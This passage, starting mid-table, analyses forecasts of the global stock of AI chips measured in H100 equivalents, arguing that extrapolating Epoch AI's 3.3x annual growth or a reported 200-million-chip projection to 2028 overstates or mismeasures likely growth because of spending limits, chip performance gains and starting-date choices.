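| 2026 | 66 million | 53 million | 24% |
| 2027 | 218 million | 137 million | 59% |
| 2028 | 719 million | 345 million | 108% |

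After one year, the difference is no larger than the uncertainty in many of Epoch's estimates, but after three years the forecast is more than twice as high. For the stock to grow from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 719 million by the end of 2028, sales would have to quadruple in 2027 and again in 2028.

The required spending makes the forecast look even less likely. If growth stayed at 3.3x a year through 2028, companies would buy about 500 million H100e that year, 38 times as many as in 2025. If performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, those chips would cost about $2.2 trillion in 2025 dollars. Even on the 2.5x path, the chips sold in 2028 would cost about $0.9 trillion, nearly five times what companies spent in 2025.

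The problem is larger in longer forecasts. Epoch AI projects the capacity of Blackwell chips to run AI models from 2026 to 2032 using growth of 3.4x a year, which compounds to about 1,500-fold over six years. If sales grow 2.5x a year, the compute stock grows only about 270-fold in the six years after 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the capacity to run models also depends on memory. Given the 4.6x growth that Li found for agentic work, the 3.4x projection could be too low at first and still be far too high by 2032.

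### The forecast of 200 million chips

A New York Times article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, published on 29 July 2026, shows how much the choice of unit and starting date matters. As quoted by Chip Briefing, it extends the nine-month doubling to the end of 2028, which would take its count of AI chips from 20 million to about 200 million.

The unit may be right. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025, and it also estimates computing power at that time at about 20 million H100e. The numbers match because the average chip sold up to then was about as powerful as an H100, with faster Blackwell chips offsetting many slower, older ones.

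Epoch's nine-month doubling time is for computing power, however, and part of that growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6x a year since 2015. If that continues, the number of chips needs to grow only about 1.6x a year for computing power to grow 2.5x. The number of chips would then double roughly every 19 months, from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 75 million by the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because chip numbers can change abruptly, as Google's shipments recently did.

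The starting date causes a separate error. The 20 million total is for the end of 2025, which leaves time for four doublings by the end of 2028 and would give 320 million. Counting from late July 2026 instead leaves 29 months, enough for a little over three doublings, and gives about 190 million.

The 320 million H100e is close to the 345 million on the 2.5x path. The article's 200 million is therefore too low as a forecast of computing power, below even the 253 million H100e that 2x sales growth would give. As a forecast of the number of physical chips, it is probably more than double the true number.
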